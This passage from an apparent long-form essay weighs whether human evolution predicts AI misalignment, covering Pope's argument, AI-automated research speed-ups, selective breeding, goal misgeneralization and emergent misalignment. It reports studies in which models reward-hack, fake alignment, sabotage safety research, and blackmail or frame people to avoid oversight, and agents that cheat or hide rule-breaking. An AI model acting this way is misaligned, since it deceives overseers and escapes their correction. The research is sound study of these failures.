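Pope estimates how much difference this made. He assumes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. Twenty years contain about 630 million seconds, so one brain makes roughly 1.2 billion updates in the time that selection takes to make one. Suppose culture keeps only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns:

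$$\frac{1.2 \times 10^{9}}{10^{4}} = 1.2 \times 10^{5}$$

On these assumptions, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

The calculation treats all updates as equal. Pope thinks this understates his case, because the brain is probably a better learner than selection. But it could also overstate his case, since one generation of selection acts on a whole species and might achieve far more than half a second of one child's experience. Even if one generation achieved 1,000 times as much, though, culture would still be about 100 times faster.

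On this account, individual brains improved gradually rather than suddenly becoming much more powerful, and then what people learned began to accumulate. A baby born 50,000 years ago would probably learn to drive and use a computer if a family raised her today.

Pope doesn't think AI development wastes learning on a similar scale. Developers put most of their computing power into training one large network, rather than training millions of small ones, deleting them all and slightly adjusting the code. They usually train each new model from scratch, but reusing the old work would help much less than culture helped humans. If each model takes four times as much computation as the one before, four successive models take 1, 4, 16 and 64 units. The first three total 21 units, so reusing all that work would add only about a third to the fourth model's 64.

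To get a jump for the same reason that humans did, Pope says, a developer would have to do three things:

1. Deliberately build an obvious inner optimizer, meaning a system that does its own learning inside the training process, and give it a loss function that makes no mention of human values.
2. Give this inner optimizer billions of times more optimization power than the outer process that trains it.
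3. Let it run freely, with no supervision, limits or intervention from the outer process.

He thinks no sensible developer would do this, even one who cared only about capability. In some experiments with two-level training, the inner level used 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer one. Later researchers removed almost all of the inner computation and got about the same performance.

Pope compares the argument from evolution to a warning about cars. Engineers want to build a much stronger car, and somebody tells them it may explode, because another company's cars did. They find that insane clowns from space ran that company and used landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers still have to worry about fuel tanks catching fire, but they can't learn to prevent fires by studying the clowns' accidents. Armour between the driver and the wheels, for example, would protect only against landmines.

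### Did other animals really lose everything they learned?

Another critic thinks Pope has the biology wrong. Many animals influence their offspring by means other than genes. Young animals copy their parents, mothers affect their offspring through hormones before birth, and beavers leave dams behind. About a tenth of the neurons in two regions of the monkey brain fire both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it. The critic takes this as evidence that brains had ample means of copying behaviour long before humans, and finds it strange that no other species used culture if it was such an easy source of progress.

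A commenter defended a weaker version of Pope's claim, that other animals may pass on some of what they learn but later generations do not keep improving it. The commenter argued that copying how someone cracks a nut is different from understanding why the method works, and that a beaver that grows up beside a dam has not necessarily learned anything from it.

This defence seems right, but it changes the explanation. On Pope's figures, culture would match the speed of selection if it kept about one part in a billion of what each brain learned. A chimpanzee that learns from her mother to crack nuts with a stone surely keeps more than that. If the amount of transmitted learning were all that mattered, chimpanzees would have progressed rapidly, and they have not. Something else must have been missing.

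The critic suggests that culture may have started suddenly when ideas could spread by themselves. Suppose 100 people know how to make a certain tool, and each teaches it to an average of 0.9 people in the next generation. After 20 generations, only about 12 people know it. If each teaches an average of 1.1 people, the number grows to about 670. A small improvement in teaching can therefore make a skill spread instead of disappear, even if brains improve smoothly. The critic also imagines a world in which repeating a particular 128-bit string gives the speaker magical powers. Its inhabitants might have become able to remember such a string a million years before anyone happened to say it.

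Nobody knows which explanation is closest to the truth. Fire, trade and language may all have mattered, and thousands of generations of life with culture have since changed human bodies and brains. The critic says we can't learn how human capability jumped just by listing humans' differences from chimpanzees. Chihuahuas also differ from modern wolves, but that doesn't show that the ancestors of chihuahuas already had a hidden capacity for loyalty.

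Current AI may also waste more learning than Pope allows. The critic gives the example of explaining something new to GPT-4, then opening a fresh chat and finding that the explanation has been lost. A conversation is like an animal's life in that the learning disappears at the end. Developers can save notes or train a later model on the conversation, so the loss is not complete. But if they found a much better way to keep what millions of copies learn each day, progress might jump for a reason close to Pope's own.

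Byrnes (2025) argues in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that such progress requires people to produce ideas, select the better ones, and build further ideas on those. He thinks Pope explains the first step well but leaves out the other two. Mathematicians shut in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data, because they can often tell when an idea makes sense. Byrnes thought that publicly available AI systems could not yet do all three to any great extent, though he acknowledged that this might already be out of date.

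### Can one explanation make the human case irrelevant?

Pope concludes that if we understand why human capability jumped, and that cause is absent from AI development, we have no reason to mention evolution in forecasts about AI, even as an illustration. The critic who discussed the childless communities objects that almost no historical comparison would meet this standard. He imagines a history in which civilization developed steadily over millions of years and people consciously pursued genetic fitness. That history would have been somewhat reassuring about AI, he argues, so the actual one must be at least slightly worrying.

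This is correct, because if one result would lower the probability of a sudden divergence in AI, the opposite result has to raise it. But it need not raise it by much. The more confident we are that humans diverged for a reason that does not apply to machines, the less human history should affect our forecast. The objections to Pope's biology leave a lot of doubt about why humans diverged, so the human case is still some evidence about AI.

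The critic who imagined the different history also thinks Pope's three conditions are too strict. An inner optimizer would be just as dangerous if nobody built it on purpose, and it might not need billions of times more power. It could also be dangerous while the outer process was still acting on it. Selection never stopped acting on human cultures, and groups that had few children often shrank, but selection became too slow to control cultures that changed within a lifetime. If the landmines' manufacturer had made the world's best cars until recently, the critic says, people would have good reason to ask whether other car companies could be trusted.

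### AI systems that help to build AI systems

Pope allowed that AI might take off quickly in two other ways. AI systems could do AI research, and progress could speed up sharply once they contributed more than people did, or they could seek out new training data themselves. He expected neither to produce as abrupt a change as human culture did.

The first has clearly begun. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects figures from the companies. At Anthropic, AI systems wrote over 80% of approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of research and development they completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic describes this as work that Claude, its AI model, "leads" (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI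 R&D work*). Google says its staff use AI in almost all work that involves writing code.

We can't tell from these shares how much faster research goes, because a program may write nine tenths of the code while researchers spend most of their time deciding which experiments to run. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

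*Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) gives the uncertainty around this estimate, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives results from other analyses of the benchmarks.

| Estimate | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
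| Alternative analyses of the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other companies' models | 1.4 times |

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress had doubled, for example, it would have reached only about 1.2 times its earlier speed without AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, people using the best internal model thought on average that it made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and speeding up a programmer does not speed up the whole company by as much. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report.

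The doubling warrants caution. The benchmarks mostly contain tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the conclusion. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removal in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He said details of what caused the speed-up would help other developers go faster too.

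Outsiders are also slow to see such a change because companies use their best models internally before releasing them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could still argue that the pace had stayed the same apart from one step up.

### Will the speed-up feed itself?

A doubling could be the start of a much larger jump or an improvement that soon levels off. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating without growth in computing power or human staff. They estimate that each extra point of capability, on an index that combines many benchmarks, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. In September 2026 they estimated the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents arrived,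 and thought it had been rising.

A simplified example shows why there is a threshold. Suppose each point takes 15% more research work than the last, because the easy discoveries come first. If each point makes research 9% more productive, the next one takes about 5.5% longer to reach, since 1.15 divided by 1.09 is 1.055. If the gain is 20%, each point takes about 4% less time than the last. Cunningham and colleagues stress that their model and data are very uncertain.

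Chan and colleagues cite estimates for three areas of AI research which suggest that progress would accelerate after full automation. If nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But experiments may need more computing power as models grow, and a large training run can take three months however capable its designers are. METR saw no significant bottleneck for the following 12 months, although it had little confidence in that finding.

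Anthropic's safety policy sets a formal threshold for such acceleration, roughly a doubling of the fastest earlier pace that it can plausibly attribute to AI. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

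### Do goals hold when progress speeds up?

These measurements cover only speed, and a faster company could be building systems with better or worse goals. Pope never claimed that AI progress would stay smooth, but the measurements are evidence against anyone who read his argument that way. They also don't yet show a jump like the human one. In most of this work, people use AI as an assistant, and they can still change the training that each new model goes through. According to McCandlish's summary, METR's view is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

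Pope expects alignment methods to survive this kind of progress. In 2023 he listed eight methods, including training on human ratings, and eleven recent advances in capability, such as better ways to share training between computers. He did not expect any of the advances to ruin any of the methods, though some methods would need adjusting. He made an exception for methods that depend on a network's internal structure. He also suggested testing pairs drawn from the two lists. The critic who found Pope's three conditions too strict replies that success with today's models is only modest evidence, because according to the argument from evolution, failure would come at much higher levels of capability.

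Goals could also keep up with capabilities because, in general, people often know whether they want something long before anybody knows how to do it. Byrnes, who explains this argument though he is mostly pessimistic, says he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. An AI that had learned what people want could likewise apply that knowledge to inventions nobody has thought of yet, and could ask when it was unsure.

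Byrnes doubts whether the AI would still be motivated to ask. New inventions change the choices available to whoever makes them, so an AI that did open-ended research would keep creating its own distribution shift. Suppose a research assistant has learned to report failed experiments because its supervisors always notice when it leaves one out. If it later runs thousands of experiments that no supervisor reads, it may stop reporting the failures. An assistant that cares about accurate results would look the same at the start, but it will keep reporting failures even when no supervisor reads the experiments.

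Faster progress gives people less time to discover whether a system shares the goals it was trained for. At twice the old pace, a company that spends four months investigating a suspicious result will see its newest models advance as much as they used to in eight. Chan and colleagues warn that people who do less of the research may also lose the skill to spot mistakes, and that a misaligned system could "poison" the development of its successors. Human supervisors can still correct a new model if they choose its training examples and write its tests. If they leave both jobs to the previous model, a fault in that model's goals could affect what the new one learns and keep the tests from revealing it.

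## Selective breeding: selection with a breeder who has aims

Some critics of the evolution comparison think AI training is more like selective breeding than natural selection. A dog breeder chooses the conditions her dogs live in and checks how they are turning out. She decides which puppies will go on to breed, and if one line starts to bite, she can stop breeding from it. Nobody chose the conditions in which human ancestors lived or checked what they were turning into.

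In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to *AGI Ruin*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls natural selection a relatively weak analogy for AI training, mainly because developers can shape training deliberately. He thinks people bred for friendliness and *corrigibility*, a willingness to accept correction, would quite likely stay friendly and corrigible across the whole range of present human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people carefully ran the breeding programme all along, he finds it plausible that it would break down only at abilities far beyond ours. One commenter, who agreed with almost everything else in the essay, was pretty uncertain about this.

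Christiano had gone further in an earlier discussion. He said that evolution did nothing to prepare humans for new conditions, so it resembles AI training by someone who takes no precautions. Even a fairly careless developer could do better, for example by training the AI in situations where nobody seems to be watching. He also thought that making an AI corrigible is easier than making a species care about one precise goal. Corrigibility is more like docility, which an animal can have for many reasons, such as low fear or a liking for people. He saw a reasonable chance that humans could already breed docile superhumans using basic methods.

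A critic of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* later developed the comparison using dogs. Developers choose an AI's training text and design its rewards, much as breeders choose a dog's surroundings and mate. Dogs have lower levels of stress hormones than wolves, and most modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. The exceptions are mostly breeds that people selected for aggression. On this view, it doesn't matter that dogs don't try to maximize their fitness, because their breeders wanted something else and largely got it.

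The same critic thinks breeding resembles AI training in a way that child development doesn't, because a breeder or an AI developer can decide what to reward. If a child enjoys humiliating a classmate, her parents can't change what her brain finds rewarding.

### Forty years of foxes

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began to breed silver foxes in Siberia for tameness alone. His colleague Lyudmila Trut described the experiment in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). The researchers started with 30 males and 100 females, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. Once a pup was a month old, an experimenter tested it every month by offering it food by hand and trying to stroke it. When the foxes were seven or eight months old, the researchers sorted them into three classes: the lowest for those that fled or bit, the middle for those that tolerated handling, and the highest for those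 that wagged their tails and whined. They usually bred from no more than 5% of the males and about 20% of the females. They gave the foxes no training and little human contact, so that any change would come from inheritance.

By the sixth generation, some pups whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters like dogs. The researchers added a new top class for them, the "domesticated elite", and Trut reports how it grew:

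| Generation | Share of foxes in the elite class |
|---|---|
| 10th | 18% |
| 20th | 35% |
| 30th to 35th | 70–80% |

Belyaev's institute also bred a line from its most hostile foxes, and the foxes in that line became more aggressive towards people. Selection could therefore make the same species tamer or more aggressive, depending on what the breeders wanted.

Some traits changed although nobody selected for them, which can happen when they depend on the same genes as a selected trait. Trut found a white patch on the head in 12.4% of the tame foxes and 0.7% of ordinary farm foxes. She also found that 9.4% of the tame foxes had tails curled into a circle, compared with 0.8% of the ordinary ones.

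In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2020), Lord, Larson and colleagues question how much of this was new. They traced the founding foxes to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century. Photographs from the 1920s already show tame foxes and foxes with white patches. So some of the traits that supposedly came with tameness existed before Belyaev began, and chance could have helped spread them in a small population. Trut's own figures give little support to the floppy ears often mentioned in popular accounts, since about 230 in every 100,000 tame foxes had them, compared with 170 in every 100,000 others.

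The finding that selection made the foxes tamer still holds, but this criticism does mean that Belyaev had a head start. His foxes' ancestors had lived in cages for decades, and roughly a tenth of farm foxes were already calm around people. He may also have been strengthening a disposition that all young foxes have, since ordinary pups become fearful at about six weeks and the tame ones did so at nine weeks or later.

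### Choosing the cage instead of the hen

Belyaev selected for almost exactly what he wanted. An egg farmer can easily select for the wrong thing. She keeps several hens in each cage and wants as many eggs as possible, so she might breed from the hens that lay the most. But a hen can also affect how many eggs her neighbours lay. The number of eggs from hen $i$ is

$$y_i = d_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j$$

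Here $d_i$ is the number she would lay without influence from the others, and $a_j$ is the effect that cage-mate $j$ has on her. Her own effect on her neighbours, $a_i$, does not appear in her egg count, so a farmer who compares individual hens will miss it.

Suppose four peaceful hens share a cage and each lays 200 eggs a year. A bully who takes more than her share of the food lays 20 extra eggs, but each of her three cage-mates lays 30 fewer. If one of the four is a bully, she lays 220 and the others lay 170 each, so the cage produces 730 eggs instead of 800. The bully is the best layer, so the farmer breeds from her. If the farmer keeps choosing the best layer until all four hens are bullies, each lays 200 + 20 − 90 = 130, and the cage produces only 520 eggs, 35% fewer than it did with four peaceful hens.

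William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, tried a different criterion in *Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages* (1996). He housed hens with the same father together and selected or rejected each family as a group. A hen that injured her sisters now reduced her family's chance of selection. Keeping relatives together helped because a cage's results then reflected genes that its members shared and could pass on.

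Annual mortality among the hens in these shared cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the third. By the fourth, it was similar to the 9.1% among unselected hens that lived alone. Over the experiment, average survival during the year rose from 169 to 348 days, and the number of eggs per hen, including hens that died, rose from 91 to 237. Most of the increase in eggs came from hens living about twice as long. Their rate of laying rose less, from 0.52 to 0.68 eggs a day.

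The speed of the change surprised Muir. The unselected hens lived in separate cages, so the comparison can't rule out that conditions in the shared cages also improved between generations. *Incorporation of Competitive Effects in Forest Tree or Animal Breeding Programs* (2005) reports a more direct comparison, in which Muir bred two lines of quail for weight over 23 rounds of selection. In one line he considered only how a bird's genes affected its own weight, and in the other he also considered their effect on its neighbours. The first line did not get heavier, and more of its birds died as selection continued. The second gained about half a gram per round, without a rise in deaths.

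Muir changed the selection criterion so that harm to other hens counted against a family. He did not have to measure aggression or find its cause. In AI terms, he corrected an outer misalignment. A company could make the farmer's mistake if it had ten AI systems working on one program and rewarded each for the number of tasks it finished. A system that broke the others' code might then get the highest reward. Rewarding the whole team would discourage this, but it would also reward a system that contributed nothing.

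### How far the comparison goes

The experiments support part of Christiano's case. Breeders can select for social dispositions, and when they see a bad side effect, they can change what they select for. Natural selection doesn't guarantee friendliness. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper about what natural selection can tell us about AI, describes the process as ruthlessly competitive and says altruism evolves only under specific conditions. The philosopher William MacAskill points out that evolution strongly rewards a desire to gain power or make copies of oneself, whereas AI developers can train against it.

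But breeders may not notice every side effect. A member of MIRI's staff, speaking for himself, gives the example of tigers, whose bright orange coats are easy for humans to see but evolved to be hard to see for deer and other prey, which have trouble distinguishing orange from green. AI developers may have blind spots too, and he expects AI systems to vary in many more ways than dogs, because a dog breeder starts with a familiar animal. He notes that even dog breeders have produced bulldogs and pugs that struggle to breathe.

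Pugs also show that people don't always correct a problem they've noticed. The dogs' breathing difficulties are well known, but many buyers like flat faces, so breeders have had a reason to keep producing them. An AI company might similarly discover that its chatbot flatters people and hesitate to change this because customers enjoy it.

Another participant replied to the tiger example that developers have far more control than breeders, since nobody could breed a dog to speak perfect English. He also cited evidence that networks trained separately on different data can learn very similar internal representations, so training may be more predictable than the staff member suggested. The staff member still thought nobody knows how to choose training examples that reliably produce the intended goal, and the other participant agreed that this was a serious danger.

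Breeders working with a familiar species can also start from individuals that already have the trait they want. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* argues that breeding friendly humans might be much easier than aligning AI, because friendly humans already exist and aligned superhuman AI doesn't. Belyaev had the same advantage, since some of his foxes were already calm. Language models have a partial substitute, because their training text describes human kindness, along with much else.

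The *Critical review* also warns that people in a breeding programme might learn to game its tests. Belyaev's foxes could not have known that their response to an outstretched hand would decide whether they bred. Suppose a hypothetical programme tests 100 people, of whom 20 are truly friendly and always pass. If a tenth of the other 80 can fake friendliness, 28 people pass and 8 of them (29%) are faking. If nine tenths can fake it, 92 people pass and 72 of them (78%) are faking. The same test becomes much less useful as more people learn to fake friendliness. This problem could also arise with AI systems that understand how their developers evaluate them.

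Christiano suggests letting capable and friendly overseers run the breeding programme. For AI, this could mean using one trusted system to help train a slightly more capable one, so that the overseer is never far behind. A person would then not have to judge a mind far cleverer than her own, but the approach depends on the first overseer being as friendly as it seems.

Belyaev had to judge foxes mostly by their behaviour, whereas AI researchers can also partly examine a network's internal workings. MacAskill counts this among the reasons to be more hopeful about AI than the evolution comparison suggests. A defender of the book replied that its argument rests not only on evolution but also on the assumptions that some faults are hard to find and that others appear only after an AI has thought for a long time or built new AIs. Better tools for looking inside networks would weaken the first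 assumption, but they may not reveal a motive that hasn't formed yet.

A commenter also objected that the breeding comparison ignores how conditions would change once an AI had great power. Giving a potentially disloyal general one battalion at a time won't necessarily reveal what he would do with the whole army, because he may wait until he has all of it before he rebels. Nor can anyone test how a person would behave as emperor of the galaxy, since the person wouldn't believe the test was real. Dogs have never had the power to replace their owners. The critic who proposed the comparison with dogs admits that superintelligent dogs might create perfect owners for themselves and neglect or even kill the real ones. Sincere affection for people could still lead dogs to do this.

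He answers that breeders who gradually made dogs more intelligent could also select for a deeper concern for humans, checking the results at each stage. Developers could similarly improve an AI's values along with its abilities. This would help with faults that appear while the system is still weak enough to correct. It would help less with a preference for better owners that has no effect until the dogs are able to create such owners.

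## What trained AI systems show

One critic of the evolution argument thinks people should stop relying on it, because researchers can now train AI systems in different ways and watch what they do in new situations. He thinks even poor evidence of this kind is better than a broad comparison with evolution. That comparison was a reasonable place to start in 2005, because nobody had built an AI system whose goals were worth arguing about. He likens it to using the average death toll of past wars to guess how many people will die in a coming one. Someone might start from that average, but it adds very little once she knows which armies will fight and with what weapons.

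Such evidence is easy to misread because bad behaviour can have several causes. A system may have learned the wrong goal, its developers may have rewarded the wrong thing, or someone may have set up a test incorrectly. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the first two causes by how much reward the system earns while it misbehaves. If it earns a lot, the developers rewarded the wrong thing, which is called outer misalignment. If it acts skilfully but earns little, it is pursuing something other than the reward, which is called inner misalignment.

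### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A computer generates the levels, so a player can't succeed by memorising a few of them. Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to play, giving it a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The network still skilfully reached the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

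The designers rewarded exactly what they wanted, but the network missed the reward once the coin had moved, so this was inner misalignment. As in the maze with red doors, two goals had earned the same reward throughout training. The result also shows that gradient descent, like natural selection, can produce a system that behaves as if it had a goal other than the objective it was optimized for.

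Another experiment looks even more like the human taste for sugar. The network earned its reward by opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was nearly always worthwhile. When the researchers switched to twice as many keys as chests, the network went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were now useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

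The CoinRun failure was easy to prevent. When just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the network went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that networks learned to find coins anywhere, even when the coin's position varied only within the last fifth of the level during training. More variation was needed in a maze where the network had to find a piece of cheese. The network kept heading for the top right-hand corner until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area during training.

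Nobody arranged the ancestral environment so that sugary food would sometimes be unhealthy. A developer can, with little effort, arrange training so that two goals her system might confuse sometimes require different actions, provided she has thought of both. That isn't hard when the goals are reaching a coin and reaching a wall, but a system that handles a company's accounts could have learned to pursue any of thousands of things that accompanied good accounting in training.

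The word "goal" also needs care here, because two parts of the network learned different things. One part chose actions and the other predicted reward, and training used the predictions to improve the choices. The predictions were highest when the character was touching the end wall, but when the researchers made the wall passable, the character ran through it all 114 times it got there. So the first part had learned something like "go right" and the second something like "the wall is good", and neither had learned to value the coin. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate a mesa-optimizer.

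### From insecure code to praise for dictators

The networks in these experiments were trained only on games. A chatbot has already learned human concepts from text by the time its developers start to correct its behaviour, so it may go wrong in other ways.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues discovered one of these ways, which they called *emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned language models, which means they trained finished models further on a small set of examples. In each of about 6,000 examples, a user asked for help with a program and the assistant wrote code with a security hole, without warning the user. Afterwards the models sometimes praised Nazis, lied about simple facts or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the models gave misaligned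 answers in 20% of samples on eight questions the researchers had selected, and in 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two other sets of examples. In one, the assistant wrote secure code, and in the other it wrote the same insecure code as before, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. Neither set produced broad misalignment on the standard questions. Since the insecure code was identical with and without the request, the difference in results must have come from what the situation implied about an assistant that would write it.

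Emergent misalignment doesn't fit neatly into either category. The training examples demonstrated bad behaviour, but they didn't include scores for opinions about dictators. It is more like the wolves whose ears grew because their legs did, since training changed one thing and something connected to it changed as well.

Many researchers think that the connection is a kind of character. To look for it, Nadaf had a model with 14 billion weights read the same answers twice, first with instructions that described the speaker as reckless and then with instructions that described the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were the same, any difference in the model's internal activity came from the description of the speaker. The differences were similar across four unrelated subjects, including programming. Blocking this pattern of activity while fine-tuning the model on bad examples reduced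 the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding the pattern to a model that had not been trained on bad examples raised the share to as much as 45.4%.

That is good evidence that the pattern matters, but it comes from one researcher and one model. Blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the method did not separate that behaviour from the broader misalignment. When Nadaf fine-tuned the model on Betley's code, plain insecure code led to misaligned answers no more often than the version for teaching did. That contrast, which made the original finding striking, may be weaker in smaller models.

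Human text is the obvious candidate for the source of such a character, since it contains many villains. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity as it read test questions, before any narrow fine-tuning, and used it to predict how misaligned the model's answers to those questions would be afterwards. This worked even for the version of the model that had only learned to predict text, so some of what shapes the later misalignment was already in place before anyone trained the model to be an assistant.

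*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports that misaligned fine-tuning strengthens internal features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and that adjusting single features can raise or lower misalignment. Further training on human-written documents did not reliably make models broadly misaligned, but training on questions and answers with the same content did. Training a model on text about villains therefore seems to cause much less misalignment than training it to give a villain's replies in the assistant's role.

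*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says it is unresolved why such narrow training spreads. Some researchers point to an existing character, some to the intentions that the examples imply, and some to the training process. The process may well play a part, since according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), one group has argued that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment on a single task. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) argues that training a model against its own beliefs can be enough to cause broad misalignment. It builds on an earlier finding that training on mathematics problems with invalid solutions made a model more inclined to give "evil" answers.

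Human text probably gives models some human-like dispositions, but models don't hold them quite as people do. A programmer told to cut corners on security does not usually start to admire dictators, as some models trained to write insecure code have. The model behaves more like a reader who infers a character's whole personality from one chapter.

### Fixes that hide the problem

Mixing bad training examples with plenty of good ones does not always prevent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI. When a fifth of the training examples contained insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful conversations, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. The rate rose to 22.3% when the researchers asked the same questions with an instruction to format each answer as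 Python code.

Training a model on recipes produced a similar result. A fifth of the recipes were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, and the others were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user said he was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when he said he was bored on a fishing trip.

This resembles shard theory's account of human values, in which rewards create influences that particular situations activate. It also makes testing harder, because the change in conditions that matters could be as small as a mention of fish, and a developer who doesn't know what was in the bad examples is unlikely to guess it.

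### Cheating that spreads

Developers seldom train a model on bad examples deliberately, but they may reward bad behaviour by accident. *Reward hacking* means getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. For example, a model that has to write a working program might instead make the tests stop before they can find an error. This is outer misalignment by Langosco's criterion, because the model scores very well.

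In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users, tried to sabotage safety research and pretended to be aligned. Training had rewarded only the cheating. The most reliable remedy was to reword the instructions during training so that cheating was acceptable. The models still cheated, but the wider misconduct did not appear. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises the study.

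Jose and Stastny repeated this on Llama 3.3, Meta's 70-billion-weight model. They trained it on 103 programming problems whose tests contained mistakes, so that a correct program would fail. The instructions hinted at ways to cheat. The researchers then put the model in situations that tempted it to misbehave. In one, it could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system that would detect misaligned AI. In another, it could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that had learned to cheat behaved worse in these situations than models that had not. But if the training instructions had said that cheating counted as aligned behaviour in this case, the models that learned to cheat behaved about as well as those that never cheated.

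The models learned different things in the two versions, even though the reward and the rewarded behaviour were the same. Similarly, a boy who bluffs his grandmother at poker and a boy who lies to her about money both gain by deceiving her, but we don't expect the poker player to grow up dishonest.

Rewording the training instructions does not reliably prevent the problem. Jose and Stastny mention that another team repeated the experiment on other models and found no measurable benefit. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained with reworded instructions may misbehave when given those instructions again, and sometimes when given harmless instructions of a similar form. Most of the models in those experiments learned by imitating examples that another model had written. The problem was smaller but still present when GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers, which is closer to how reinforcement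 learning works.

Jose and Stastny also tried to change the model's beliefs before it learned to cheat. They trained it on about 56,000 generated documents, such as magazine articles, that described reward hacking as a useful way to find weaknesses in a test. The model then spoke well of reward hacking and defended the view in debates. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had learned to cheat without seeing the documents. On a combined measure in which higher is worse, its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the association they were meant to break. A developer who had interviewed this model before the last stage of training would have got the answers she hoped for, but they would have misled her about the effect of that training.

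### Correcting failures that have a test

These experiments set out to produce misaligned models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how far AI systems could repair such models. They gave agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to fix, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on small language models with between 2 and 7 billion weights. Each attempt could use about half an hour on a single chip, and the methods could not rely on copying a stronger model's behaviour.

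The measure of success was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{score before}}$$

If a model tells the truth in 40% of cases and training raises this to 91%, the training has closed 51 of the 60 missing points, or 85% of the gap. The researchers used three to five tests for each fault and combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root. A method that failed completely on one test therefore scored zero, however well it did on the others.

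For all ten faults, the best methods also helped on a test that the agents had never seen. They also worked in models up to 4.7 times as large and in nearly all of a set of longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Methods that an agent developed against only one test did not carry over in this way, a failure like the one in the coin example. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for the human researchers in the study. The comparison is unfair to the 28 humans, who each had up to eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing how it did. The agents' best result was also the highest of roughly 150 attempts, so luck will have inflated it.

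Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs because the agents cheated, which was the fault they were supposed to cure. Some agents resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, and others hid a step that broke the rules.

Natural selection could not test and revise its results like this, which supports the critics who say that human evolution exaggerates the difficulty. But the study covers faults that people already knew how to measure, and a model could score better because its goals have changed or only because its behaviour has changed in situations like the tests.

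### Agents that attacked real companies

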